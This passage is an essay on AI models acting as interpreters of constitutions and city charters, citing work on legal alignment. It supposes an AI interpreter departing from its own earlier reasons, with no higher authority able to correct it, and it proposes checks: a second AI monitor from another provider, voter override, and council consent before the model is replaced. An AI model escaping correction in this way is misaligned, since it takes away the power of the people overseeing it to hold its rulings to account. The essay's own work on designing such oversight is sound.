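Something like this already happens on a small scale when AI models interpret the constitutions and similar documents their companies write for them, which they have to do in every conversation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out that guidance on applying a principle such as "uphold fairness" consists of a few short scenarios. It also describes research on collecting past decisions to guide a model in new cases, much as precedents guide a judge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) argues that models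 are already acting like judges, so law and AI alignment both have to ask how to bind powerful interpreters in situations that lawmakers did not foresee. The company can still retrain the model in these cases, though.

Kolt and colleagues see reason-giving as part of the answer because it partly makes up for the public's inability to watch its agents in real time. They suggest that requiring legally valid justifications could help keep AI systems in check even where direct human oversight is no longer practical. But their examples of decision-makers who must give reasons (agencies, corporations and trustees) all answer to courts. If no one has the power to act on a bad justification, the duty to give reasons only provides material for critics.

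Human supreme courts have the same problem. Caputo cites *Dobbs* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court overruled its own abortion precedents. The majority said that following precedent was a norm but not an "inexorable command". The dissenters accused the majority of abandoning the principle, and no higher court could decide between them. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart compared a final court to a scorer whose decisions nobody can appeal. The players can still say that the scorer got a call wrong, because the rules exist apart from the calls. But if they accept enough wrong calls, they are playing a different game, in which the scorer can choose any score.

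Human judges have colleagues who dissent, successors who may reverse them, and reputations to protect. The designers of an AI interpreter have to provide substitutes for these checks.

| Who could enforce the 30-day reading | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The city's voters | Override the ruling or amend the charter | They are slow and may not notice |
| Officials who carry out rulings | Refuse to apply the ten-day reading | They become the real interpreters |
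| Whoever controls the model | Retrain or replace it | They can also change rulings they dislike |
| A second AI system | Block rulings that conflict with earlier reasons | It may share the first system's errors |

Anyone with the power to decide what the earlier reasons meant would become the final interpreter. The city can reduce this problem by having a second system, from a different provider, detect conflicts without resolving them. It would only flag that ten days conflicts with 30. The flag would suspend the new ruling until the AI interpreter acknowledged the change and explained it, as *FCC v. Fox* requires of agencies. Voters or an elected council would then have a fixed period to reject the ruling. The AI interpreter's rulings would remain final in ordinary cases, but not when they departed from its earlier reasons.

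A mayor who can choose the next version of the model may get a different interpretation of "fair notice" without the interpreter having to overrule anything. The charter should therefore have a separate rule requiring the council's consent to any replacement, and a public comparison of both versions on past cases before the vote.
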